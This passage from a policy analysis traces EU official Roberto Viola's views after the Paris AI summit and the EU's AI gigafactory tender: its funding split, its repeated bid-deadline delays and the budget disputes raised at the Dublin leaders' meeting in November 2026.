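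Judging by the dates, Paris seems to have brought the summits closer to the views Viola already held on investment. In September 2024 he had also wanted a coalition of safety institutes, but Paris moved the summits away from that.

His position seems to have changed only on simplification. In September 2024 he wanted rules to be "straightforward yet effective", but he described the AI Act as something to apply and did not suggest changing it. By March 2025 he thought parts of it could be simpler. The Paris summit may have contributed to this, but a new College had also taken office in December 2024, and von der Leyen had publicly promised to cut red tape. A Director-General would be expected to follow that line with or without a summit. Even then he wanted the standards that would make the Act work, which suggests he had not adopted Vance's view.

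### The gigafactories since Paris

By April 2025 the Commission wanted five gigafactories at €3 billion to €5 billion each, according to De La Feld (2025) in *EU plans to build five Gigafactories to develop cutting-edge artificial intelligence models*. When it opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, about three weeks after Viola had mentioned the gigafactories in Geneva, it wanted up to seven. The Commission expected about €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*.

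The Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the €10 billion as funding on offer, but most of it was not yet guaranteed. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains how the funding works. In Paris the Commission had spoken of grants and equity. Under the 2026 tender, private companies must instead pay for construction, and the public authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is running.

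The EU will contribute at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match that contribution. If the infrastructure costs €3 billion, the EU will contribute at most €510 million. The EU has committed €1 billion in total from its current budget, and a further €4 billion depends on the budget that begins in 2028.

The operators will have to find customers for the rest of their capacity. The tender allows them to sell to large foreign technology companies, because European demand may be too small at first. Open Future objects that the EU may be trying to depend less on these same companies. This is a serious problem because the plan's supporters justify it by European independence, but a gigafactory with too few customers would also do little for that goal.

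The Commission has also postponed the deadline for bids. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it had moved from 12 November to 3 December because there had been no offers. The lack of offers is less worrying than it sounds, since companies rarely submit such large bids three weeks early. But the Czech journalist Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, then reported a further delay, to 4 February 2027. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to bid, complained that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional.

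EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) reports that they discussed industry and responsible development with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. That morning Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, wrote that the gigafactory plan was not yet fully under way because member states were fighting over competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 budget. Unless member states settle that budget before February, companies will have to bid while four fifths of the EU's share is still only planned.
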